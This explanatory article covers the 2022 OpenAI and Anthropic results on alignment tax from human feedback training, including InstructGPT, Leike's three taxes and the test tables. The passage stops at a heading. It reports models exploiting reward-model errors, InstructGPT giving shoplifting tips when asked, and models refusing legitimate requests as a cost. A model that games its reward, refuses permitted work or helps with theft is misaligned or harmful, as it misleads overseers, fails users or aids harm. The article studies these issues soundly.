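# The 2022 findings of a negative alignment tax, and whether they were welcomed or feared

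## Background: human feedback training and the alignment tax

An alignment tax is the extra money, time or loss of ability involved in making an AI system do what people want, compared with building it without that effort. In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that build large language models, reported that training their models on human judgments reduced ability only slightly, and on some measures increased it, making the tax negative. The trained models also behaved better, and people found them more useful.

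Some people concerned with AI safety welcomed the finding of a negative alignment tax, because a company needs no persuading to adopt a safety method that improves its product. Others came to fear it, because a better product brings in money that pays for more powerful AI sooner. Both reactions depend on how human feedback training changes a model and what one counts as an alignment tax.

### Base models

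Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. A model with only this training is called a base model. The best known in 2022 was OpenAI's GPT-3, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts). GPT-3 could summarise, translate and answer questions, because continuing a text sometimes requires those skills, but getting it to use them on request was harder.

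OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) shows how two models responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 produced only more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, because a line like the prompt might well come from a list of exercises on the web. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". The version that OpenAI had trained on human feedback answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

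Skilled users could get around the problem by writing a better prompt. One method is few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before the real request so that the most likely continuation is another answer of the same kind. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the research paper behind OpenAI's announcement, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues wanted a prompt that would make the comparison between GPT-3 and their own models fair. Two of them held a competition to find one, each spending an hour with GPT-3. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant.

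Fortune (2022) observed that OpenAI already had an alignment problem in the only product it sold. Ouyang and colleagues call the base model's objective misaligned because predicting the next word on a webpage is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. This modest sense of "alignment" doesn't assume that GPT-3 had aims of its own.

### Training on human feedback

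OpenAI's remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a three-step procedure. About 40 contractors supplied the feedback, and the resulting models are called InstructGPT.

1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, some of which they had made up themselves and some of which came from OpenAI's customers. The resulting collection covered about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 further on these answers. The model was still predicting the next word, but on text in which a request is followed by a proper reply.
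2. **The reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each ranking yields a good deal of data. On these comparisons OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. (Anthropic's papers call the same thing a preference model.)
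3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, with no human in the loop. The reward model scored each response, and a standard algorithm, PPO, adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

In the second step, the reward model assigns each response a single number, r. The predicted chance that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A leads by one point, it is 73%, and if A leads by two, it is 88%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the predicted chance that one beats the other. Because only the gap between scores affects the prediction, the reward model's zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it at the average score of the contractors' own demonstrations.

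The third step needs a brake. The reward model is only an estimate of human taste, and a language model under enough pressure to score well will find responses that the estimate overrates. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model of step one. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the step-one model gives it, and β sets how much drift costs. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was after step one pays a penalty of about 2.3β, and it has to earn that back in reward.

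The method relies on contractors' preferences, and OpenAI changed its instructions to them between training and the final evaluation. During training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when it conflicted with avoiding harm. In the final evaluation, they asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what they really cared about. They also acknowledge that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values at large. So when someone reports that alignment carried no tax, much of that "alignment" is plain helpfulness, which customers also pay for.

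The method came out of safety research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked better. A reward model learned from their choices, and the agent trained against the reward model. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define with a formula. Christiano and colleagues were scaling up an existing idea, and they cite several groups who had tried learning from human comparisons in simpler settings from 2011 onwards. Researchers at OpenAI, including Christiano, then applied the method to language, at first for tasks such as summarising text.

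Christiano and colleagues open their 2017 paper by saying that removing the need for a formula would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL" and extend the reach of machine learning in general, so the commercial promise was visible from the start. They were also motivated partly by safety, since an agent that maximises a badly chosen formula may do something nobody wanted. On some tasks, their agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the game's or simulator's true reward. They suggest this happened because people reward partial progress in a way that is easier to learn from. This was an early, small case of human feedback improving performance, five years before the results on language models.

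### The term and the worry behind it

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to Paul Christiano's 2019 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, and notes that Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who had long warned about advanced AI. In the talk, Christiano describes a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what its owner wants and having one that is competent. The tax is the gap between the two, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Christiano posted the slides that October in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), where the researcher Rohin Shah explained the term in a comment as the extra technical cost of safety.

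The EA Forum's reading list on the alignment tax includes a February 2017 essay by Yudkowsky, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, which describes the tax as extra time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people in all areas.) Yudkowsky compared a careful project with a reckless one, each building a very powerful future machine, and nobody could measure that difference in 2017.

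In December 2021, Askell and colleagues applied the phrase "alignment tax" to existing models. They worried that an aligned model might be weaker than a raw one. Their alignment method was at first only a long prompt, so they could check by running the same tests with and without it. Small models did worse with the prompt, presumably because it confused them. The largest models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did about as well or slightly better, including at writing short computer programs. They called this second result a "bonus".

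An alignment tax was something to fear because it could put safer firms at a competitive disadvantage. If two firms have equally capable base models and one gives up some capability for safety, its customers can leave for the other. OpenAI wrote in January 2022 that alignment methods that make models worse at tasks people care about are "less likely to be adopted in practice". The reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, describes the two extremes. Nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if there is no tax, but at the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness and the choice is between an unaligned AI and none.

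Christiano saw two ways of dealing with a tax between these extremes. Companies and governments can become willing to accept it, through persuasion or agreements that bind everyone, or researchers can reduce it. Work on RLHF mostly takes the second approach, and a negative tax would exceed its goal.

### Three taxes, and how to measure one of them

The term "alignment tax" covers costs that behave differently. Leike separated them in an essay, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The essay dates from the weeks after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, since it mentions ChatGPT and a LessWrong user, Orpheus16 (2023), in *[Linkpost] Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, had shared it by 6 January 2023.

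Performance taxes are losses of ability relative to an unaligned baseline. Development taxes are the researchers' time, computing and payments to people who give feedback that alignment work requires. For InstructGPT, Leike guessed that these came to 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Time-to-deployment taxes are the months between having a base model and having one fit to release. The steps of RLHF must be done in order, and each usually needs some repetition and debugging. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote his essay, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three months because it could reuse data and code. He did not expect that saving to last, because at some point models would do work that people struggle to judge, and the existing method would no longer align them.

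How much these taxes matter depends on the setting. Leike argues that even a modest performance tax can be too much in a competitive market. A tax matters less for an AI that does alignment research inside a laboratory, because it does not compete for customers. If that research would cost 1% of the price of developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%, which a laboratory might well accept.

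The 2022 claims are mostly about performance taxes, which Leike first defines by comparing the scores of the base model and the aligned model on some capability X, such as answering questions about a passage. If the base model scores Z and the aligned model's score, Z′, is lower, there is a performance tax on X.

Nobody can say what a few points on a benchmark are worth, so Leike proposes measuring the tax in computation. If the aligned model needs T% more computation when it is used to raise its score from Z′ back to Z, the tax is T%, which anyone who knows the price of computation can convert into money. A simple way to use the extra computation is "best-of-n", in which the model writes n answers and the best one is kept.

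In Leike's first example, the aligned model always needs best-of-2 to catch up, so the tax is 100%. In the second, it needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, and Leike multiplies 4 by 10% to get 40%. A reader on LessWrong noticed that the second calculation does not follow the same rule as the first. For 100 tasks, the base model writes 100 answers. The aligned model writes one answer for each of 90 tasks and four for each of the other 10, which makes 130, so the tax is 30%.

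Leike's figure includes every answer on the hard tasks, even the first, which the base model would also have had to write. In general, if a share f of tasks needs n answers each, the tax is f × (n − 1). This gives 100% for the first example and 30% for the second, whereas Leike's second rule would give 200% for the first. The slip doesn't weaken the essay's argument. However, the conversion works only if something can pick out the best of the n answers and if some number of answers will close the gap, which won't happen if the model has lost the ability altogether.

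When Z′ is higher than Z, the tax is negative, and the base model needs more computation to catch up. Suppose it needed four answers on every task to match one answer from an aligned model of the same size. The aligned model would then use a quarter of the computation, a tax of −75%. A negative tax is also called an *alignment bonus*. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a September 2024 essay, sets a stricter condition, that the system must be more capable because of its alignment. A higher score alone cannot establish this, because RLHF combines several things, and the part that raises the score may not be the part that makes the model safe.

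Even the sign of the tax depends on what one measures. Ouyang and colleagues saw a tax on standard tests of reading comprehension, common-sense sentence completion and translation from French, where scores fell during RLHF. But their contractors preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-3's, which suggests a negative tax. Leike thinks the standard tests omit the largest factor, usability. He calls the tax on usability "significantly negative" for most uses because base models are so hard to steer. But he adds that human preference ratings don't account for content restrictions, such as a model turning down a legitimate request.

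Whether the tax is positive or negative also depends on the comparison model and how it is prompted. GPT-3 is a weak baseline when given only an instruction, as the moon-landing prompt shows, but a stronger one when given a carefully chosen few-shot prompt. The same trained model could therefore show a bonus over a base model prompted by a novice and a tax when an expert writes the prompt. Size matters too, since the prompt that reduced the ability of Anthropic's small models had almost no effect on that of the large ones.

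## InstructGPT: a small trained model preferred to a much larger base model

Before InstructGPT, OpenAI had found that human feedback could make up for a model's smaller size, though only on one task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. Contractors compared each model's summaries with those written by the posts' own writers. In 61% of comparisons, they preferred the summary from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback. A model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate the writers' summaries, was preferred in 43%.

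Some of that lead came from length. The contractors tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models trained on feedback came to write as much as the limit allowed. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the OpenAI post that announced the work, correcting for length lowers the win rate of a 6.7-billion-parameter model from 70% to 65%. Length also explains about a third of that model's lead over a model of the same size trained by imitation, so most of the effect remains. But because of the cost, OpenAI did not test whether spending the same budget on better demonstrations might have let plain imitation catch up. The InstructGPT results leave a similar doubt.

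### What OpenAI trained and tested

InstructGPT had to handle almost anything a customer might type. OpenAI announced the models in January 2022, and Ouyang and colleagues published the paper in March. They trained models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters using the three steps described above. They used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three sizes, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

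At each size they could then compare five versions of the same network. The first was plain GPT-3, and the second was GPT-3 with the best few-shot prompt that two of the researchers had found. The third was GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the contractors' demonstrations. The last two had gone through RLHF, one of them with ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data mixed in. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the version with the added text.

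Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers using the Playground, a web page for trying out models. Almost 46% asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, and another 11% asked for ideas. Classification and question answering, which academic tests favour because a computer can mark them, made up only about 18% of use. More than 96% of the data was in English. For the main test, contractors judged the models' answers to about 3,200 prompts from customers whose data the researchers had not used in training.

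### What the contractors preferred

The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 85% of the time (plus or minus 3 points) and over GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt 71% of the time (plus or minus 4).

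On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a document, labellers found that InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT also kept to explicit limits more often, such as a request for two paragraphs or fewer.

Some of this improvement came from the first step of RLHF, which trains the model to imitate demonstrations. The paper's opening chart shows how often each version was preferred to the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations. Plain GPT-3 did worst. A few-shot prompt improved it a good deal, training on demonstrations improved it further, and reinforcement learning clearly improved it again. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT was preferred to the demonstration-only model of the same size 73.4% of the time (plus or minus 2).

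Inverting the formula that converts a gap in reward scores into a chance of winning gives a rough estimate of the size of each step. A win rate of p corresponds to a gap of ln[p / (1 − p)].

- InstructGPT's 85% against plain GPT-3 is a gap of about 1.7.
- Its 73.4% against the demonstration-only model is a gap of about 1.0.
- The remaining 0.7 belongs to the demonstrations.

By this estimate, demonstrations accounted for about 40% of the improvement and reinforcement learning for about 60%. The few-shot prompt produced a gain of about 0.8, roughly half of the total, and took a researcher an hour or so. These approximate numbers put the prompt slightly ahead of the demonstrations. The paper's chart shows the reverse, and the margins of error are wide enough to allow either.

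The comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning may also overstate the benefit of reinforcement learning. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the demonstration set, and customers supplied the other 1,430. Customers also supplied about 80% of the prompts in the comparison set and all of those used for reinforcement learning and for the test. The demonstration-only model was therefore trained on few prompts like those in the test, and some of RLHF's advantage may come from more relevant data.

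Another experiment in the paper shows how much the choice of data can matter. The researchers trained GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which turn academic language tests into written instructions. These models did no better than GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

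### What the models lost on standard tests

While the contractors' ratings rose, scores on four academic tests fell. SQuAD consists of questions about passages, including some that can't be answered from the passage. DROP is similar, but its questions often require counting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model chooses among several continuations of an everyday scene, only one of which makes sense. The fourth test was French-to-English translation, scored by how closely the output matches a human translation.

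The table gives Ouyang and colleagues' scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, zero-shot (with no worked examples in the prompt) and few-shot. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF plus original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
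| DROP | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Ordinary RLHF lowered the model's zero-shot SQuAD score by about 20 points and its translation score by a third or more. The model trained only on demonstrations already showed some of these losses, most obviously on zero-shot DROP, where it had lost nearly 12 points. RLHF improved other scores. Zero-shot accuracy on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, rose from 56% to 70%.

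### Mixing the original text back in

The researchers' remedy was to keep giving the model some of its old work during reinforcement learning. They call the result PPO-ptx, after the PPO algorithm and the pretraining text. Ordinary RLHF maximises the reward minus the penalty for drift. PPO-ptx adds a third term:

γ log π(x)

Here x is a passage from GPT-3's original training data, π(x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that passage, and γ sets the weight of this term. Each update therefore pushes the model both to write answers that the reward model scores highly and to predict ordinary text well. The researchers used eight passages from the original training data for every answer that the model wrote in reinforcement learning, and set γ to 27.8. The extra work doubled the training time.

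Ouyang and colleagues tried relying on the drift penalty to do this job, since its purpose is to keep the model close to where it started. They raised its weight to 2.0, a hundred times the normal value, in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. SQuAD and DROP scores still did not recover fully, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts. A model can stay close to its original behavior on those prompts and still get worse at French, because hardly anyone in the training data asks for French, while the text the model was originally trained on is much more varied.

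With the mixture, the 175-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag and matched it on few-shot SQuAD. It remained about 3 to 5 points behind on translation and about 4 behind on zero-shot SQuAD. On zero-shot DROP, it recovered only about 2 of the 14 points it had lost. The contractors' preferences hardly changed, so the mixture did little harm to the quality that customers noticed.

The repair may be incomplete. The researchers chose γ by looking at SQuAD and DROP, so the recovery on those two tests partly reflects tuning for them. The improvements on HellaSwag and translation are better evidence, since neither test guided the choice. When the researchers doubled the length of reinforcement learning for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, its scores on SQuAD and DROP fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below. They also warn that training on the original text may restore unwanted behavior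 along with useful skills.

For these reasons, Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF in March 2022 as a "low-tax" technique, a milder claim than a negative tax. The version they published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, omits the phrase and says that they could undo most of the losses. OpenAI had gone a little further in its January announcement, pointing out that the trained models beat GPT-3 on several academic tests. Even so, the large gain was in the contractors' preference for the trained models' outputs.

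The small model in the headline result did much worse than GPT-3 on tests. With few-shot prompts, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 55.9 on HellaSwag and 27.7 on translation, while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 79.1 and 39.9. InstructGPT was also more than 10 points behind on both SQuAD and DROP. The contractors could still prefer it because it usually attempted what the customer wanted, and GPT-3 often didn't. Their preference doesn't show that it was as capable as a model 100 times its size, and a later section discusses whether the training added any new ability.

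The same pair of models can therefore show a large negative tax or a large positive one, depending on the task. The computation needed to write a word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the small model uses less than 1% as much as GPT-3. By the measure Leike later proposed, the tax was about −99% for these contractors and prompts. A customer who needed good translations would still have had to pay for the large model.

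### What the training cost

Ouyang and colleagues measure training computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations a second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 of them. For the 175-billion-parameter models, learning from demonstrations took 4.9 (0.13% of GPT-3's total) and RLHF with pretraining text mixed in took 60 (1.6%), which is less than 2% together. The researchers add that the data and all the experimental runs also cost only a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they don't give a figure.

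The training also took human labour, which OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) puts at about 20,000 hours of feedback. That is an average of about three months of full-time work for each of 40 contractors.

Leike's guess of 5 to 20% in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* is several times higher than the "under 2%" figure because it also counts the researchers' own effort, writing the software, and hiring and managing contractors. Leike thinks that most of the cost does not depend on the size of the model. If so, the same work on a base model ten times as expensive would add only about 0.5 to 2%, although Leike expects companies to put more effort into aligning bigger models.

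Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the moment, OpenAI could serve its customers better by spending more on aligning existing models than by training larger ones. They limited this conclusion to the kinds of task their customers brought. It is still a strong commercial argument, because a company could improve a model more with 60 petaflop/s-days of further training than by making it 100 times bigger.

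### How far to trust the preferences

Two contractors who compared the same answers agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons. Random disagreement can't have created a lead of 85 to 15, though, because it pulls a win rate towards 50%.

A shared bias among the contractors would be more serious. OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers, who then trained them and answered their questions in a chat room. As a check, the researchers hired a second group that had not taken the screening test or produced any training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and its members agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time. The check is useful but limited, because the second group came from the same hiring companies. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, three quarters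 were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. The contractors had not written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what the customers wanted.

The prompts are a more obvious problem. Customers had written them for an earlier version of InstructGPT, which learned from demonstrations and had been in testing since early 2021. These customers had learned that they could just ask for what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which often set up a pattern for the model to continue. The results hardly changed, except that InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger sizes. This answers much of the objection, but it doesn't show how the models would have fared with the general public, since OpenAI was admitting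 customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees.

The contractors sometimes rewarded answers that a user would not want. The researchers had told them to value answers that admit uncertainty, and suspected that this taught the model to hedge. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it, then discussed the cannonball's size, weight and density. In August, OpenAI reported another loss that its tests had missed: some customers found InstructGPT much less creative than the base models. On average, though, customers preferred InstructGPT.

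The models those customers used differed from the ones in the paper. A footnote to OpenAI's announcement describes their training method as "similar but slightly different". According to OpenAI's later description, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate demonstrations and model answers that contractors had given the top score. Only its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with reinforcement learning. The popularity of the earlier model is therefore better evidence about training on human judgments in general than about RLHF.

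### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Better answers are not necessarily safer, so the researchers tested safety separately. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions meant to elicit common myths, the March paper reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Two of the test's creators pointed out to the researchers that an automatic marker had exaggerated the improvement. Human markers found a small but real gain, and the NeurIPS version says only "more often". The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which the contractors had preferred to the much larger GPT-3 but which was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of its own size.

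To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences, many of them unpleasant, and had both people and an automatic scorer rate the continuations. When the prompt asked for a polite and respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic ones than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. At 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT's average automatic score was 0.234 and GPT-3's was 0.231. Because its training had made it better at following requests, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, scoring 0.400 to GPT-3's 0.285.

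Measured bias did not fall. One of the two tests uses pairs such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that he had completed the repair" and the same sentence with "she". The researchers calculated how evenly a model divides its probability between the two versions, as an entropy in bits, where 1 is an even split and 0 is total certainty about one version. With no instruction, InstructGPT and GPT-3 scored almost the same, at 0.737 and 0.735. When the prompt asked for respect, InstructGPT fell to 0.696 and GPT-3 rose to 0.796, so by this measure the request made InstructGPT more biased. The measure is crude because it counts any strong preference as bias, including one that goes against the stereotype. The researchers found no clear pattern in which sentences the model favoured.

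Ouyang and colleagues suggest that their models' greatest limitation may be that they usually follow instructions, even when doing so could cause harm. For example, when asked for ways to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, including one about getting away with murder, while InstructGPT gave practical tips. The researchers had prioritized helpfulness during training and left teaching refusals for later work, partly because a model that learns to refuse may also start turning down innocent requests. Refusing innocent requests would count as an alignment tax, but the InstructGPT results could not include it because OpenAI had not yet tried to make these models refuse.

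## Anthropic's result: better test scores in large models, and a remaining cost in helpfulness

OpenAI left refusals for later work, but Anthropic was already training for them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained both to help users and to avoid harm. It came out in April, a month after the OpenAI paper in which Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF a low-tax technique. Bai and colleagues went further, answering the question of whether alignment training weakens a large model with "an almost-categorical no".

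Anthropic's larger models did slightly better on standard tests after alignment training than before. The researchers called such gains "alignment bonuses", reusing a word that Askell and colleagues, many of them the same people, had used four months earlier for the effect of a long prompt. But models trained to be harmless as well as helpful were less helpful than models trained only to be helpful.

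### How Anthropic trained its models

Bai and colleagues trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. The largest was less than a third the size of GPT-3.

Anthropic's procedure was simpler than OpenAI's. Anthropic skipped the demonstrations written by contractors and started with models trained to predict, without the long prompt of Askell and colleagues, the same next words that a model would predict with it. It then trained reward models of up to 52 billion parameters, compared with OpenAI's maximum of 6 billion, and used them for reinforcement learning. It did not mix in any of the original training text, which OpenAI had needed to recover its losses on academic tests.

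Anthropic's researchers penalized the model for drifting from its starting point, but they gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 and suspected it was unnecessary. The drift usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points of reward. A 0.1-point lead raises the predicted chance that a response is preferred from 50% to only 52.5%.

The feedback came from crowdworkers, most of them in the United States. They held open-ended conversations with a model, saw two responses at every turn and picked one to continue with. In helpfulness conversations, they asked for help with any task that text could handle and chose the more helpful and honest response. In harmlessness conversations, which researchers call red teaming, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery. They chose the *more harmful* response to explore how far the model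 could go, and the reward model then learned to score the less harmful response higher.

The main dataset contained about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. For their final models, which they call "online" models, Bai and colleagues retrained roughly once a week for about five weeks and had the workers compare answers from the newest versions. This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons between better answers. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, workers clearly preferred a model trained partly on these newer comparisons.

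The researchers mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. The two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, which the researchers considered poor compared with similar projects, including InstructGPT. The large models' better test scores therefore came from training on noisier feedback than OpenAI's.

### Scores on seven language tests

Bai and colleagues compared the trained models with their base models on seven tests. Five are multiple choice: MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects; OpenBookQA and the easy and hard halves of ARC, which cover school science; and HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes that OpenAI also used. In Lambada, the model predicts the last word of a passage. In TriviaQA, it answers factual questions, such as which musical featured a certain song, without being given options.

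Without worked examples in the prompt, the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher after RLHF on every test except TriviaQA. With worked examples, their average score stayed about the same. Smaller models scored worse after RLHF on a wide variety of tests, which the researchers describe as a severe alignment tax.

A likely reason the gains appeared only zero-shot is that worked examples and RLHF partly serve the same purpose. The examples show a base model what kind of answer the test requires, and a model trained with RLHF needs them less. Bai and colleagues propose that a model that truly follows instructions should do as well zero-shot as an unaligned model does few-shot, and they write that they were very far from meeting this standard.

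TriviaQA may be the exception because it depends heavily on stored facts, and conversations about which answer is better supply few new ones. The test's format could also have contributed. Reinforcement learning narrows the range of what a model is likely to write, and Bai and colleagues warn that a rigidly formatted test may require wording that a trained model would rarely produce. In that case, the score understates what the model knows.

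These results look much better than OpenAI's for ordinary RLHF, partly because the two companies chose different tests. OpenAI had reported its biggest losses a month earlier, in translation and in answering questions about a passage. Anthropic's seven tests include neither task, so Bai and colleagues' claim that their models improved on "virtually all evaluations" doesn't cover them.

HellaSwag allows a more direct comparison, and Anthropic did better on it. Its large models improved without the added text that OpenAI's largest model had needed. The companies' methods differed in so many ways that nobody can tell from these papers which difference mattered.

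The reward model is one candidate, because a weak one gives the language model more errors to exploit. To measure this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against the first reward model and used the second as a check. The two scores agreed until the language model had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first reward model gave clearly higher scores than the second, a sign that the language model was exploiting errors specific to the first. Larger reward models were more robust to this, and OpenAI's was small by comparison.

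### Why size seemed to matter

Bai and colleagues put the boundary between an alignment tax and a bonus at about 10 billion parameters. The figure is rough because they had no model between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters. It also applies only to their method, since OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model had shown an alignment tax under ordinary RLHF.

Bai and colleagues caution that the way Anthropic collected its feedback may have made the small models look worse. The workers had almost always compared answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models were trained on few of the weaker answers that small models write. Training was also less stable for small models, and the researchers trained the large ones for longer, so size was not the only difference between the models being compared.

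The question format also favoured large models. On most of the multiple-choice tests, the prompt listed all the options before asking for the answer. Large models scored higher with this layout and small ones scored lower, so scores on some tests appear to jump suddenly at a certain size, which Bai and colleagues call "arguably misleading". The layout alone would not create a bonus, because the base models were presumably given the same one. But if a small model can barely understand a question, its score is poor evidence of how training affected its knowledge.

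Anthropic applied RLHF to models that had already absorbed the long prompt, but compared the results with plain base models, so the prompt may account for some of the improvement. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because Askell and colleagues had found that absorbing the prompt slightly lowered Lambada scores at every size, while after RLHF the large models scored above the base models on Lambada. Anthropic dropped the prompt step in later work, having seen little benefit from it compared with reinforcement learning.

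Bai and colleagues did not find the advantage of size surprising. Other researchers had shown that large models learn new tasks from fewer examples and forget less of what they already know. If behaving well is one more skill, a large model can add it to the others. They also concluded that safety researchers may need to study models near the state of the art, because a team that studied only small models would have decided that alignment hurts performance. Anyone worried about a race to build larger models would find that conclusion less welcome than the improved test scores.

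### Programming and summaries

The programming test was a good check on whether the bonus extended beyond conversation. Bai and colleagues applied the usual RLHF to models they had already trained on Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The feedback contained hardly any code, and most of the workers probably couldn't program well. The researchers then tested the models on HumanEval, where a model is given the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and has to write the rest. A computer runs the result to check that it works.

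RLHF again made small models worse and large models better. The researchers left out the 3-billion-parameter model because they had trouble keeping its training stable.

Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, which could make a single attempt more reliable but reduce the chance that one of many attempts succeeds. Bai and colleagues therefore gave the 52-billion-parameter models up to 100 attempts at each problem. They tried ten combinations of the settings that control randomness and used the best one for each model. The trained model did better at every number of attempts they tested, from 1 to 100.

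The gains were modest, though, and prompting did slightly better than RLHF. When the researchers gave the code model without RLHF a few sample conversations with a helpful assistant, including a couple of programming examples, it beat the RLHF model at many of the attempt counts tested. In the prompt, the assistant says before presenting its code that it has tested the code and knows it is correct. A model that predicts text would be more likely to produce good code after such a claim. So on this test, at least, a good prompt could achieve most of the gain without RLHF.

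A base model given buggy code tends to write more bugs, because that is what usually comes next in such a file. Bai and colleagues hoped that an aligned model would write correct code anyway, but RLHF brought no improvement.

The researchers also found one clear loss. On answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, the models trained with RLHF were better than a base code model at telling popular answers from unpopular ones, but worse at predicting the text, which was the base model's original ability. The researchers attribute this loss, which few customers would mind, to training for a different goal.

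Bai and colleagues write that alignment training combines easily with special skills "such as coding or summarization", but for summarization they tested only reward models. They trained some on their own conversations, some on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries and some on both. A large reward model trained on both was as good at judging each kind of text as a model trained on that kind alone. They did not test whether a language model trained this way also writes good summaries.

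### How far the training moved the models

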